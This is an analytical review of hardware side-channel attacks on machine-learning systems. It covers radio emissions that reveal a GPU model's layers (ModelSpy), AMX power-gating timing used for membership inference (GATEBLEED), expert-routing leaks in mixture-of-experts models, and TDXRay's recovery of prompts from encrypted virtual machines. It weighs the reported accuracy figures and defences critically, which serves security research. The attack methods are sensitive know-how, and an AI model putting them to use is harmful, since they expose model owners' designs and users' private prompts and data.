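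The team trained a neural network to label every reading with the step that produced it. On an Nvidia Titan V, it labelled 96.8% of readings correctly. Convolutions raised that average, because they made up three quarters of the readings and are long and easy to recognise. The classifier was right on 99.6% of the readings from convolutions but only about half of those from the sigmoid, a common activation function. It still recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks.

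Layer settings have to fit together, which helped the team correct their estimates. In an ordinary convolutional layer, the width of the output follows from the other settings:

output = ⌊(input + 2 × padding − kernel) / stride⌋ + 1

The stride is how many pixels the kernel moves at a time, and the padding is the number of blank pixels added at each edge. The brackets mean rounding down. With an input 32 pixels wide, a padding of 1, a kernel of 3 and a stride of 2, the output must be 16 pixels wide. If the first estimates put this layer's output at 17 and the next layer's input at 15, both should be 16. The team searched for the whole numbers that satisfied every such rule and were closest to their estimates. They needed to know the size of the input. In the published version, Maia and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the batch size, which is the number of inputs the GPU processes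 together.

In *CLAIRVOYANCE*, Liang, Zhan and colleagues moved the observer two metres away, and then behind a drywall partition 16 centimetres thick. They picked up radiation from the memory clock of an Nvidia RTX 2080, the signal that times data transfers in the card's memory. The radiation's strength rises and falls with memory use. GPUs vary the clock's frequency slightly to spread its radiation over a wider band and meet interference limits, and the team had to undo this spreading before they could make out the model's layers through the wall.

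They then identified the layers by eye. A convolution looked like an arc with a gap at the end. Pooling layers, which shrink the image, were too brief to see, but the team could infer one when the next convolution took about half as long as the last. The length of a segment also gave clues to the layer's settings. In one series of tests, a layer lasted about 14,200 samples with 32 kernels, 27,500 with 64 and 52,800 with 128. But some very different settings produced overlapping lengths, so an attacker might need several recordings to tell them apart. Liang and colleagues called the work preliminary, showing traces from VGG-16 and ResNet-18 but giving no overall accuracy.

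### How ModelSpy turns radiation into a list of layers

Like Kraken's antenna test, ModelSpy treats the GPU as an accidental AM radio transmitter. Voltage regulators, memory clocks and the circuits that refresh the memory all give off regular waves, called carriers, and the network's activity changes their strength:

received signal(*t*) = carrier(*t*) × activity(*t*)

The team did not isolate which circuit produces the signal. The memory clocks of all five cards they tested run above 6 gigahertz, yet the team could detect the same inference anywhere between 5 and 6 gigahertz. They attribute this to abrupt changes in memory traffic, which spread the signal's energy over a wide band. They listened at 5 gigahertz, just below the frequencies that Wi-Fi uses. The antenna and receiver fitted in a 20-litre backpack.

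Software then removes brief spikes, evens out the signal's strength and reduces the recording to 10,000 readings a second. On a GPU with a 2-gigahertz clock, each reading would cover 200,000 clock cycles, which is too coarse to find a single weight. Layers last long enough to find, because the test inferences took 0.12 seconds on average and ran through about 15 layers, so a typical layer would span roughly 80 readings.

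ModelSpy labels the recording moment by moment instead of comparing it with a catalogue of known architectures. A catalogue would fail on anything new and could never be complete, since even with only five types of layer, a network of 100 layers has 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, possible sequences. A transformer first processes the whole recording, so that each label can reflect what comes before and after it. A classifier then assigns a layer type to every reading. Finally, small networks estimate settings such as kernel size for each reading, and ModelSpy uses the most common estimate within each layer.

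Training this system requires many labelled examples. Radio recordings are slow to label, because the receiver has no record of when the GPU moves from one layer to the next. The team therefore trained it first on logs of memory traffic from inside their own GPUs, which Nvidia's profiling software can record and label automatically. The logged traffic rises and falls at nearly the same moments as the radio signal. The team used logs from 2,300 networks and radio recordings from only 260 others. Adding the logs to the radio recordings raised accuracy from 92.5% to 97.6% for layer types and from 86.2% to about 94% for settings.

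### What the accuracy figures mean

Those results come from tests on 260 networks that were not in the training set, using five consumer graphics cards from Nvidia's RTX 30 and 40 series, with the antenna one metre from the computer. ModelSpy estimated settings least accurately for LSTM layers, at 78.3%. LSTM is an older design for processing sequences, and its layers consist of many very short operations.

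The 97.6% for layer types has the same weakness as Maia and colleagues' figure: it is measured per moment, so longer-running layers get more weight. Edit distance is stricter. It is the number of layers that someone would have to add, remove or change to correct the recovered sequence, divided by the number of layers in the real one. ModelSpy's average was 0.14, or about one correction for every seven layers. For ResNet-101, a much deeper image network, it was 0.20, or one in five. Xiao and colleagues describe the attack as extracting the complete architecture, which seems too strong for deep networks. At this distance, ModelSpy is still a large improvement on Maia and colleagues' method, which scored 0.49 when retrained on the same radio recordings.

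The test networks were new to ModelSpy, but like the training networks, they were variants of a few popular designs or random combinations of standard layers. The team warns that types of layer missing from the training data, such as convolutions with even-sized kernels, are difficult to extract. So a company that has invented a new type of layer may be one of the harder targets, even though it has the most to lose from a leak.

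### Distance, walls and unfamiliar equipment

The team tested other conditions on one card, the RTX 3060 Ti, with 100 unseen networks in each condition.

| Condition | Layer types correct | Settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line of sight | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind glass | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Behind wood | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Behind concrete | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi router two metres from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |
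| Busy Wi-Fi router one metre from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Antenna five metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Antenna seven metres away | 42.3% | Not stated |

ModelSpy reports a working range of six metres, but its best accuracy figures were measured from much closer. Walls made little difference, although the paper reports no result for a wall combined with a distance of five metres, which would be closer to its scenario of an attacker in a corridor outside an office.

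Accuracy falls sharply near the limit of the range. Between five metres and seven, the share of layer types identified correctly fell by half, although a radio wave in open space loses less than a third of its strength over that distance. A modest loss of signal could therefore defeat an attacker at the edge of the range. A better antenna could extend the range, however. In a preliminary experiment, the team used a parabolic dish from more than ten metres away, but they gave no accuracy figures.

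Unfamiliar software or hardware reduced ModelSpy's accuracy as much as distance did. When the team trained it on networks running in PyTorch and tested it on networks running in TensorFlow, another software library that carries out the same layers differently, it identified only 66.9% of layer types correctly. Training on both libraries brought the figure back to 95.0%. When ModelSpy was trained on one card and tested on another, its accuracy averaged 86% or 92% within a generation, depending on the generation, but 70.5% across generations. An attacker can largely avoid this problem by buying the same card as the victim, if they know which one it is and can afford it.

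### What a stolen architecture is worth

An attacker who recovers an architecture without its weights can train it on their own data to get a working model. ModelSpy retrained four recovered image networks on CIFAR-10, a public set of small images in ten categories, and each came within one percentage point of the original's accuracy. The copies had the same training data and settings as the originals, which an attacker would often lack, but the result suggests that the remaining errors in the recovered architectures matter little in practice.

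The team also used the recovered architectures to create adversarial examples, images with small alterations that make a model misclassify them. An attacker who can't see inside the target designs these images to fool a substitute model, and they are more likely to fool the target too when the two models are alike. Compared with an ensemble of standard architectures, ModelSpy's reconstructions raised the success rate by an average of 22.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 19.8 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, with a column for the most successful of the four wrong architectures.

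| Target | Ensemble | Best wrong architecture | ModelSpy's reconstruction | Exact architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17% | 17% | 44% | 47% |
| VGG | 31% | 40% | 49% | 49% |
| ResNet-34 | 42% | 60% | 64% | 68% |
| ResNet-101 | 41% | 56% | 56% | 58% |
| Vision Transformer | 24% | 20% | 59% | 59% |

Much of the benefit seems to come from learning which family the target belongs to. Against ResNet-101, the reconstruction did no better than ResNet-34, a smaller model in the same family. The gain was largest for AlexNet and the Vision Transformer, which had no close relative among the alternatives. Similarly, Maia and colleagues found that substitutes from any of three ResNet designs fooled ResNet-18 in more than 92% of attempts, compared with 10% for AlexNet. A rough reconstruction may therefore be nearly as useful for this purpose as a perfect one. But an attacker who can learn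 the family another way, such as from a company's publications, gains much less from the antenna.

Maia and colleagues also list commercial motives. Finding a good design takes time and money, and someone with a copy of a model avoids the fee that some companies charge for each query. Xiao and colleagues add that a better substitute could help an attacker copy the model's behaviour through queries or work out whether a certain person's record was in its training data, though they tested neither attack.

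Recovering a model's architecture could also be a first step towards recovering its weights. BarraCUDA's attackers had to know the architecture in advance. ModelSpy might supply it, but they would still need a probe on the chip. Companies that run a fine-tuned public model have little to hide in its architecture, but an attacker might learn which public model they started from.

### From one desktop card to a rack of GPUs

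The ModelSpy experiments support the claim in Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* that someone could walk past an office and leave with the architecture of the model running there, but only for a small network on a single desktop card. The experiments did not include data-centre GPUs, a server with several GPUs running, or a metal rack enclosure. The earlier antenna test that recovered one of three weights from a metre away also used a single consumer card.

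Large language models usually run on many GPUs. In pipeline parallelism, a common arrangement, each GPU holds a different group of layers and several work at the same time, so an antenna would receive a mixture of signals from different parts of the model. Xiao and colleagues suggest separating the GPUs' signals with several antennas, an approach their conference slides call a "potential solution". This may be difficult because the GPUs in a server are normally identical and sit close together. They would radiate at similar frequencies, so a filter that removes Wi-Fi wouldn't remove a neighbouring GPU's signal.

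Maia and colleagues tested workstations with several GPUs and had no trouble isolating one of them, as long as the power cables were more than seven millimetres apart. But their sensor was almost touching the cable, so their result is weak evidence of what an antenna across the room could do. Some servers might also be easier to read than a desktop, because operators often split every layer across several GPUs, which then do similar work in step, and their signals might reinforce each other. None of the three teams measured this with an antenna.

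There is little evidence on language models, even for one GPU. ModelSpy did well on variants of BERT, an early transformer that analyses text, with an average edit distance of 0.093. For larger models, Xiao and colleagues show one trace from Llama and another labelled ChatGPT, without specifying which ChatGPT model. Both traces have visible patterns, but they report no accuracy for either. Mixture-of-experts models would complicate the attack further, because their computation depends partly on the text.

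Batch size may also matter. All of ModelSpy's main tests processed at least 64 inputs together, which keeps the GPU busy and strengthens the signal. A busy commercial service would probably run batches that large, but a private assistant that answers one person at a time might not.

On machines with several GPUs, an attacker may do better with software than with an antenna. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) used a program on the same system to measure contention and activity on the links between Nvidia GPUs. They could tell which of 18 scientific and deep-learning applications was running, and found that some information leaked even between separate virtual machines on Google's cloud. Identifying an application reveals much less than listing a model's layers, but they did it on real multi-GPU hardware.

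### Defences and what they cost

Xiao and colleagues propose masking the GPU's radiation with radio noise. Because the signal extends from 5 to 6 gigahertz, a jammer would have to cover a band that includes Wi-Fi and could disrupt the office network. Their router test is weak evidence that jamming works, though they cite it as support. ModelSpy still identified 88.4% of layer types with the router a metre from the computer, and at two metres the router had almost no effect. An effective jammer would need to be much stronger than the router or transmit on the frequency the attacker is using.

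ModelSpy also proposes running decoy networks on the same GPU, which slows down the real one and raises costs. The paper doesn't test this, but Maia and colleagues measured something similar with their cable sensor. Unrelated work had to take up 45% to 50% of the GPU's capacity before their method's accuracy fell below half. Using that much capacity for decoys would be expensive, and it might protect less than this result suggests, because they had trained their classifier only on clean signals. An attacker who expected decoys could include them in the training data.

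Maia and colleagues also tried adding layers whose results the model discards. Their classifier identified the extra layers correctly but couldn't detect that their results went unused, so the recovered architecture was wrong. The delay grows in proportion to the number and size of the extra layers. Liang and colleagues suggest a version that needs less computation, such as inserting ten ReLU layers in a row. ReLU is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so applying it again changes nothing. They didn't test whether this would mislead an attacker.

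Processing one input at a time would weaken the signal without adding dummy computation, but it leaves much of an expensive GPU idle. Its effectiveness also depends on the hardware. Maia and colleagues expected a single image to be too little for their sensor, while Liang and colleagues, with a newer card, found that one 96-by-96-pixel image produced radiation strong enough for their attack.

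## Timing a power-saving feature: GATEBLEED

Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) showed in *GATEBLEED* that a program running on the same processor core as a model can learn private facts about the model by timing one of its own instructions, without a probe or antenna. The attack exploits power gating, which cuts power to an idle unit and makes the next instruction that needs the unit wait.

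### How the delay becomes a leak

The unit, Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), multiplies small matrices. Intel has built it into the cores of its Xeon server processors since their fourth generation. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when AMX is fully on. The longer the unit sits idle, the further the processor powers it down, and the same instruction then takes about 600, 6,000, 9,000 or finally 20,000 cycles, with the longest delay roughly 10 microseconds. The deepest power-down state saved only 3.6 watts on the test processor, which drew 138.5 watts in that state and 142.1 watts with AMX fully on.

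Intel had not documented these stages, so the team had to find what caused them. They fixed the clock frequency, turned off the core's ordinary sleep states, changed the numbers they multiplied and varied the power limit, and all five delays remained. Intel confirmed the findings. The delay therefore reveals only how long ago something on that core used AMX, not what data was multiplied.

This is harmless unless a model's use of AMX depends on something private, as it does in an early-exit model. Such a model checks its confidence partway through and skips the remaining layers if its confidence is high enough. Suppose a 24-layer model stops after layer 12. It stops using AMX, which starts to power down. When the operating system next runs the attacker's program on that core, the program times one AMX multiplication, which is slow. If the model had run all 24 layers, the unit would still be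 on and the multiplication would be fast.

An early exit also shortens the model's total response time, which developers can hide by adding dummy instructions so that every query takes equally long. But dummy instructions that do nothing don't use AMX, so the unit still powers down.

The exit matters because models tend to be more confident about examples they saw in training. Membership inference attacks use this tendency to tell whether a record was in the training data. They usually rely on the model's confidence scores, which many services withhold for that reason. GATEBLEED gets a rough indication of the model's confidence from timing, without seeing any output.

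### What the attacker needs

The membership attack requires an attacker who can send queries to the model and run a program on the core that processes them. The program does not need special privileges or to share memory with the model. The attacker submits the record in question and then times AMX, so no other user is involved.

This version of the attack requires the attacker's program and the model to take turns on one core, which is a much stronger condition than sharing a server. An operator could block it by giving the model its own cores. Encrypting the model's memory would not block it, because the same delays appeared inside SGX, Intel's older trusted execution environment.

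The paper also covers attackers who time the model's responses over the network. In one test, a Transformer's total running time differed by about 500,000 cycles between training examples and others. A gap that large is easier to detect remotely, but padding is meant to hide such gaps.

### The experiments

GATEBLEED tests its attack on an Intel Xeon Gold 5420+. The simplest target was a six-layer network that classifies handwritten digits and can exit after its second layer. Over 20,000 trials, the attack identified which path the network had taken 99.72% of the time, and it misclassified a full run as an early exit in 0.54% of cases. The two paths took essentially the same total time, so timing the responses would not have distinguished them.

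They then built a mixture-of-experts model with two experts, one of 24 layers and one with fewer. A deeper expert keeps AMX busy for longer. The table shows how often the attack identified the right expert as the difference in depth shrank.

| Difference in depth | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers or more | 100% | 0% |
| 6 layers | 96% | 3% |
| 4 layers | 82% | 10% |
| 3 layers | 69% | 25% |
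| 2 layers | 46% | 48% |

With a difference of two layers, the attack did no better than a coin toss. This limits how far the 100% figure applies to real models. The paper describes its design as mirroring Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, but Mixtral's experts are all the same size, as are DeepSeek-V2 Lite's, so GATEBLEED would have little to distinguish them by.

For membership inference, the target was a 24-layer Transformer that exits after layer 12 if its confidence is high enough. The attack flagged 78% of training examples and 16% of the others. The reported accuracy of 81% is the average of that 78% and the 84% of non-members correctly left unflagged, so random guessing would score 50%. The paper says the result rivals or exceeds attacks that use confidence scores, but it reports no tests of those attacks on the same model.

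A false-positive rate of 16% is a serious weakness when members, the records that were in the training data, are rare. Suppose an attacker checks 1,000 records, of which 10 are members. The attack would flag about eight of the 10, along with about 158 of the 990 non-members, so only about one flag in 21 would be right. Researchers therefore often report how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging just 1% of non-members. The GATEBLEED paper doesn't give this figure. It reports a precision of 0.89, meaning 89% of the attack's flags were right. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack's reported rates would give a precision of 83%, so the test set presumably contained more members than non-members.

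### What changed in the 2026 version

In 2026, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues wrote a shorter version of the paper, also titled *GATEBLEED*, for Top Picks, an annual selection of computer architecture papers. The new version is more careful in some places, describing the accuracies of 100% for expert choice and 81% for membership as upper bounds that depend on the model's routing and the noise in the experiment. It also states that finding a vulnerable code pattern is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. The 2025 paper had listed more than a dozen such patterns in popular software, including PyTorch and Hugging Face's libraries.

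The two versions also attribute the 81% to different models, the early-exit Transformer in the 2025 paper and the model with two experts in the Top Picks article. The article says the team deliberately sent training examples to the smaller expert more often, and justifies this as reproducing an imbalance reported in commercial models. It also says the training set had 784 English sentences. A model could nearly memorise that few, which would make membership unusually easy to detect.

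A summary panel in the same article describes the membership target as a language model with a billion parameters. The specifications in the 2025 paper imply far fewer, because 24 layers with a width of 256 have about 9.4 million weights, plus those in the token table. Both versions also claim 99% accuracy at inferring membership from the digit-reading network, but the 2025 paper's detailed results only give a figure for detecting whether the network exited early. An early exit doesn't show that a digit was in the training data, because a network that reads digits well is confident about most new digits too.

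Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give better evidence on whether routing reveals membership in real models, in *When Routing Reveals Membership*. They fine-tuned three open mixture-of-experts language models on three kinds of text and gave the attacker the models' output probabilities and logs of their expert choices. Using the outputs alone, the attacker found between 67% and 94% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Adding a record of which experts the model selected raised this by 2.8 to 10.4 percentage points.

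Routing therefore carries information about membership, but most of the attack's power came from the outputs. Tan and colleagues also measured how often routing data alone would rank a random member above a random non-member, where 50% is chance. The result was 52% after one pass through the fine-tuning data and 66% after two. These figures come from exact internal data, and a timing attack would have less information.

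### Reading expert choices from hardware

Routing reveals much more about the text a model is processing. Because GATEBLEED distinguishes experts by how long they run, it can't identify which of 64 equal-sized experts handled a token. Ding and colleagues solved this in MoEcho by tracking where each expert's weights are stored in memory. They used four side channels, two on an AMD processor and two on an Nvidia A6000 GPU.

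For prompts, they measured how many tokens each expert handled. On the CPU, their program competed with the model for cache space, which showed how long each expert ran, and an expert runs longer when it handles more tokens. On the GPU, they read the number of threads each expert used from a performance counter in Nvidia's profiling tool.

For responses, they identified the experts used for each new token. On the processor, the attacker moves part of every expert out of main memory before the model produces a token, then times how long each part takes to load. The parts that load quickly are those the model has just brought back into memory. The GPU method works similarly, but uses the cache of recent memory-address translations.

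For the processor attacks, the attacker must run on the same core as the victim, and both programs must share one copy of the model's software library. The GPU attack on prompts requires access to the performance counters. The attacks on responses must also track the model token by token. A server that generates tokens for several users in one pass would mix their expert choices together, a case MoEcho doesn't test.

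The near-perfect identification of illnesses described earlier applies to short prompts that follow a known template, such as a standard medical form. On freely written prompts, the attack used exact expert loads instead of side-channel measurements and picked the right illness out of 116 for 56.5% of short prompts and 68.8% of long ones. Accuracy also depends on the model's design. On TinyMixtral, a small model with only four experts per layer, the attack identified the illness in less than 10% of freely written prompts.

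### How much text the choices contain

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, set aside the question of measurement and asked how much an attacker could reconstruct from perfect routing data. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that has 24 layers and picks four of 32 experts in each. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so one layer's choice can carry at most log₂(35,960), or about 15.1 bits. Over all layers, the ceiling is

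24 × 15.1 ≈ 363 bits per token

The true amount is lower because the model uses some combinations more than others and the layers' choices overlap. Measuring how often each combination occurred lowered the upper bound to 206 bits. But identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes at most 17.6 bits, so the choices could contain far more than enough information even if most of it is redundant.

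The researchers ran the model on 100 million tokens of web text, cut into 32-token pieces, and recorded every expert choice. A small neural network that looked at each token's choices separately identified 63.1% of tokens in text it had not seen. A Transformer that considered all 32 positions together identified 91.2%, because neighbouring words help resolve uncertain ones. The web text included passwords and keys, though the paper gives no separate accuracy for them.

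The table compares this with MoEcho's results for responses, which show the difference between exact and measured routing. The models and texts differ, so only the three MoEcho rows are directly comparable.

| Work | Source of the expert choices | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nuriyev and Kulp | Exact record from all 24 layers | 91.2% |
| Ding and colleagues | Exact record from DeepSeek-V2 Lite | 93.6% |
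| Ding and colleagues | Side channel on the processor | 92.8% |
| Ding and colleagues | Side channel on the GPU | 82.5% |

Small errors in routing can cause larger errors in the text. The GPU side channel identified 94.3% of active experts correctly, but the share of tokens recovered was 11 points lower than with exact routing data. The machine was running no other heavy work during those measurements. While three other users ran the same model, the share of experts identified correctly fell to 68.3% on the GPU and 81.4% on the processor. MoEcho doesn't report how much text can be recovered at those accuracies, but it would presumably be much less.

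Nuriyev and Kulp tested noise only in simulation, by replacing some of the recorded experts with random ones. Accuracy fell, but the attack still recovered some text. Real errors may behave differently, since MoEcho's GPU method tends to add experts next to the real ones in memory. They also didn't test reconstruction from a subset of layers or from a different model than the one they trained on, and their main results only go up to 32 tokens.

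Their data came from the prefill phase and recorded the experts for each token separately. MoEcho's side channels reveal only each expert's total during that phase. So an attacker who measures hardware could use this kind of decoder on a response, but would need finer measurements to use it on a prompt. The 91.2% figure applies to an attacker who can already see the routing directly, such as the operator of one machine in a group that runs a model together.

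### Hiding the routing

The easiest protection is to expose expert choices only where someone needs them. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend handling logs of these choices as carefully as the text itself. Adding noise to the logs is less promising. Tan and colleagues cut the extra membership leak from 8.4 percentage points to 1.6 this way, but the correlation between the noisy logs and the real ones dropped to 0.59, which would make them much less useful for monitoring.

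Ding and colleagues suggest limiting side channels by restricting access to performance counters and to the system call that moves memory out to disk. Both are changes to permissions, so they should add little overhead, but they leave the other two channels open. A model could also run its experts in a random order, or do the same amount of work for every expert. Neither team measured the overhead of doing this. Kalyanapu and colleagues give an idea of the worst case, in which a model that normally uses two of 16 experts could take up to eight times as long if it ran all of them and discarded the unwanted results. The problem also affects models that skip individual neurons to save time. Jo, Park and colleagues showed in *SparSEEty* (2026) that a host can use this skipping to rebuild text from inside an encrypted virtual machine.

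### Does AMX need a redesign?

Samira Mirbagher Ajorpaz, the GATEBLEED paper's corresponding author, said in an October 2025 NC State press release, *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data*, that "effective mitigation requires hardware redesign" and that a redesign takes years to reach new processors. She called the slowdowns and extra power use of other defences unacceptable for commercial AI. The team's own measurements make this hard to accept as a general claim.

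The leak exists because AMX can be in different power stages, so one fix is to hold it in a single stage. Another is to power it off at each context switch, when the operating system switches the core from one program to another. The attacker's program would then always start with AMX powered off.

| Fix | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AMX fully on | Up to 12% | None |
| Hold it at the first power-saving stage | 8.1% | 2.5% |
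| Hold it at the second stage | 5% | 11.1% |
| Keep it in its deepest sleep between uses | None | 35% |
| Reset it at context switches, fewer than 10 a second | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| Reset it at context switches, about 1,000 a second | 11.6% | 30% |

An overhead of less than 2% is tolerable for a server that rarely switches programs. The Top Picks article calls the reset "affordable and effective" and estimates that it would use 2% to 9% more power at typical switching rates. The added running time could be a problem on a busy shared machine, but the operator could also keep other customers' programs off the model's cores.

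It's less clear who could deliver the reset. The 2025 paper presents it as a change to the operating system, using an existing instruction or something similar. In the later article, Kalyanapu and colleagues say that software alone can't control AMX's power stages. If so, the fix would need a processor firmware or microcode update, which is still much quicker than designing a new chip. Lenovo released a firmware update for its servers in June 2024, but it removes only the deepest power stages, and the local membership attack still works.

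GATEBLEED's other uses make a stronger case for new hardware. The same delay can amplify tiny timing differences within a single program, such as a web browser if browsers ever gain access to AMX. It can also serve as a covert channel that carries stolen data across a network, which the team demonstrated at about one bit every 15 seconds. Neither use depends on a switch between programs, so the reset doesn't stop them. Keeping AMX fully on would remove the delay but use the energy that power gating was meant to save. A redesign might avoid that trade-off, but the team has not built or tested one.

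## What a host can see around an encrypted virtual machine: TDXRay

The attackers in GATEBLEED and MoEcho run an ordinary program alongside the model. A cloud operator has much more power, because it decides which core each program runs on and where in memory its data goes, and it can normally read that memory. Confidential computing aims to make the operator's machine safe for customers to use by running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which on a modern server is usually a whole virtual machine.

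### What confidential computing promises

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for three parties that don't trust one another. The model's owner wants to hide its weights and architecture, the user wants to hide prompts and responses, and the service provider wants to assure both that it can't see any of this. Ordinary encryption isn't enough because the chip has to compute on decrypted data. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data are too slow for large models.

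The design therefore decrypts secrets only inside the TEE. The weights are kept encrypted in ordinary storage, and a separate key server holds the key. When the TEE starts, the hardware measures the software loaded into it and signs an attestation containing those measurements and a new public key. The key server checks the attestation, encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back, so only the program inside the TEE can use it. A user's software can check the attestation in the same way before it sends a prompt.

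An attestation shows which software is running but not whether that software is trustworthy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting all parties audit the source code and, ideally, compile it themselves to confirm that it produces the same program. The GPU also needs protection, and Nvidia's H100 can create its own TEE and exchange encrypted data with the processor's TEE. The design covers only inference and leaves out the links between GPUs, which the largest models depend on.

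The paper is less definite about side channels. Its description of hardware isolation includes protection against side-channel attacks, but its list of risks includes cache attacks and physical access. It classes both as "systemic risks" that come with the hardware, and says some systemic risks may be out of scope. Its main advice is to watch for newly disclosed flaws and install patches quickly, which doesn't help much if the manufacturer doesn't consider the leak a flaw.

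### Four ways to watch without reading

Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) is Intel's technology for encrypted virtual machines. The host never gets the encryption key, and its attempts to read protected memory return a fixed pattern instead of the encrypted data. A small program signed by Intel, the TDX Module, handles the host's requests. But the host still allocates the virtual machine's memory, schedules its work, runs its disk and network connections, and shares the processor's caches with it.

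In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) found four ways for the host's software to detect which addresses the virtual machine uses, without physical access to the hardware or cooperation from the virtual machine. The coarsest identifies the page, a block of at least 4,096 bytes. The other three identify the cache line, the 64-byte block in which a cache stores data.

| Method | What the host exploits | Finest detail | Works from another core |
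|---|---|---|---|
| SEPTrace | A function that temporarily blocks access to pages | 4,096 bytes | Yes |
| Load+Probe | How long the host's own attempt to read the memory takes | 64 bytes | Yes |
| TSX-Probe | Memory transactions that fail if they conflict with the virtual machine's cached data | 64 bytes | No |
| MWAIT-Probe | An idle state that ends when someone uses a chosen address | 64 bytes | Yes |

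SEPTrace relies on a function that hosts need for jobs such as moving a running virtual machine to another computer. When the virtual machine tries to use a blocked page, it stops, and the TDX Module reports that page to the host. The host unblocks that page, blocks the others and lets the machine continue. Repeating this produces an exact list of the pages the program used, in order.

In Load+Probe, the host tries to read a protected address and times the attempt. It gets no data, but the attempt takes longer if the virtual machine has that line in the cache, and longer still if the virtual machine has changed it. This is the only one of the four methods that distinguishes reads from writes. TSX-Probe uses a processor feature that groups several memory operations and cancels all of them if another program interferes. The host gets a yes-or-no result instead of a time, which makes this method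 less sensitive to noise.

MWAIT-Probe uses a power-saving instruction that puts a core to sleep until a program accesses a particular memory location. The host can choose a location inside the virtual machine, even though it can't read what is there. This method is noisier because unrelated events sometimes wake the core too, but it is harder to notice because it doesn't keep stopping the virtual machine.

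Hornetz and colleagues compared how well the three cache methods could recover part of one byte of an AES key. They attacked an old version of the cipher in the OpenSSL software library, a version researchers often use as a benchmark because it leaks. TSX-Probe succeeded every time with 100 encryptions for each input value tested. Load+Probe, using a timer, succeeded 99.4% of the time with 2,000 encryptions per value, and MWAIT-Probe succeeded 97.7% of the time with 5,000. OpenSSL disables this version by default, so the result measures the methods' precision and doesn't reveal a new danger to encryption.

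The paper's tool, also called TDXRay, combines page blocking with one of the cache methods. Blocking stops the virtual machine just after it has used a page of interest, and the host can then tell from the cache which lines within that page the machine touched.

### How the tokenizer reveals the prompt

The leak came from the tokenizer, which turns text into token numbers before the model processes it. It looks up pieces of text in a large table. In llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, a formula assigns each piece to one of several thousand short lists, and the program searches that list until it finds a match. Each entry has its own place in memory, so the sequence of addresses the program visits corresponds to the text of the prompt. A host that knows where each entry is can reconstruct the prompt without decrypting any memory.

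The host first finds the entries by sending its own prompts to the model and watching which pages the virtual machine uses. For Llama 3.2 1B, whose 128,256 tokens were spread over 2,175 pages, this took about six hours and roughly 4,000 prompts. The result remains valid until the program restarts. TDXRay also describes a method that uses about 120 longer prompts.

They then tested whether the host could recover a prompt that the victim processed only once. The first test used 500 one-sentence questions. The raw output contained many overlapping fragments, because the tokenizer tries out various combinations of letters, so the team had a small language model, GPT-5 nano, pick out the original question. They scored each answer by the number of single-character edits needed to correct it:

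similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer text

The second test used 500 invented customer profiles and skipped the language model. A success meant that the secret appeared word for word somewhere in the raw output.

| Result | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of recovered questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
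| Complete credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

Users would be unlikely to notice the attack, because tokenizing a question while the host monitored it took an average of 62 milliseconds for Llama and 346 milliseconds for Gemma.

The team fixed the processor's clock speed to reduce noise. Most attackers couldn't be assumed to have that ability, but a host does. Other conditions limit the result more. The victim was a purpose-built server with one virtual core, and the team assumed in these tests that the search for table entries had already succeeded. They didn't test a busy service that tokenizes several users' prompts at once. The attacker must also be able to send prompts to the service and know the model's vocabulary. The attack as tested wouldn't work against a company with its own vocabulary, but companies that fine-tune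 a public model usually keep that model's vocabulary, so they would be exposed even if their weights were secret.

Running the model on a protected GPU doesn't prevent the attack, because the tokenizer normally runs on the main processor and the attack needs no information from the GPU.

### Responses and skipped neurons

The detokenizer does a similar lookup in reverse when it turns the token numbers of a model's response back into text. Hornetz and colleagues expected this step to leak too but didn't test it. *Detokenization Leaks* describes an attack on it by a much weaker observer, an ordinary program on a personal computer with no TEE. The program has to share a core with the model through simultaneous multithreading, which lets one core run two programs at the same time.

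The attacker's program detects when the detokenizer starts and then measures activity in the core's smallest cache. It can distinguish only 64 groups of cache lines, while the models have tens of thousands of tokens, which makes many tokens look alike. From a single measurement, a classifier identified the right token less than 1% of the time. The researchers therefore sorted the measurements into 64 symbols and trained a language model to translate sequences of symbols into text, using context to choose among the possible tokens. To learn how a particular running model behaves, the attacker needs about 250 specially written queries, which take six minutes, or 7,650 ordinary ones.

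On general conversations, the attack recovered the meaning of 57% to 87% of full responses, depending on the model and setup. These figures are probably too high. Another language model judged whether the meaning matched, and it accepted a reconstruction that turned a sentence about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome into one about cyanobacteria and fungi. The researchers also matched cache measurements to existing texts instead of recording live conversations.

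This method's success rate on the opening words of a response was 30% against a live assistant, OpenClaw, compared with 62% in the corresponding controlled test. On a newer processor, the rate was 38% for the same model. Because the method fills gaps with plausible language, it would probably do badly on card numbers and unusual names, which the TDXRay attack recovered well.

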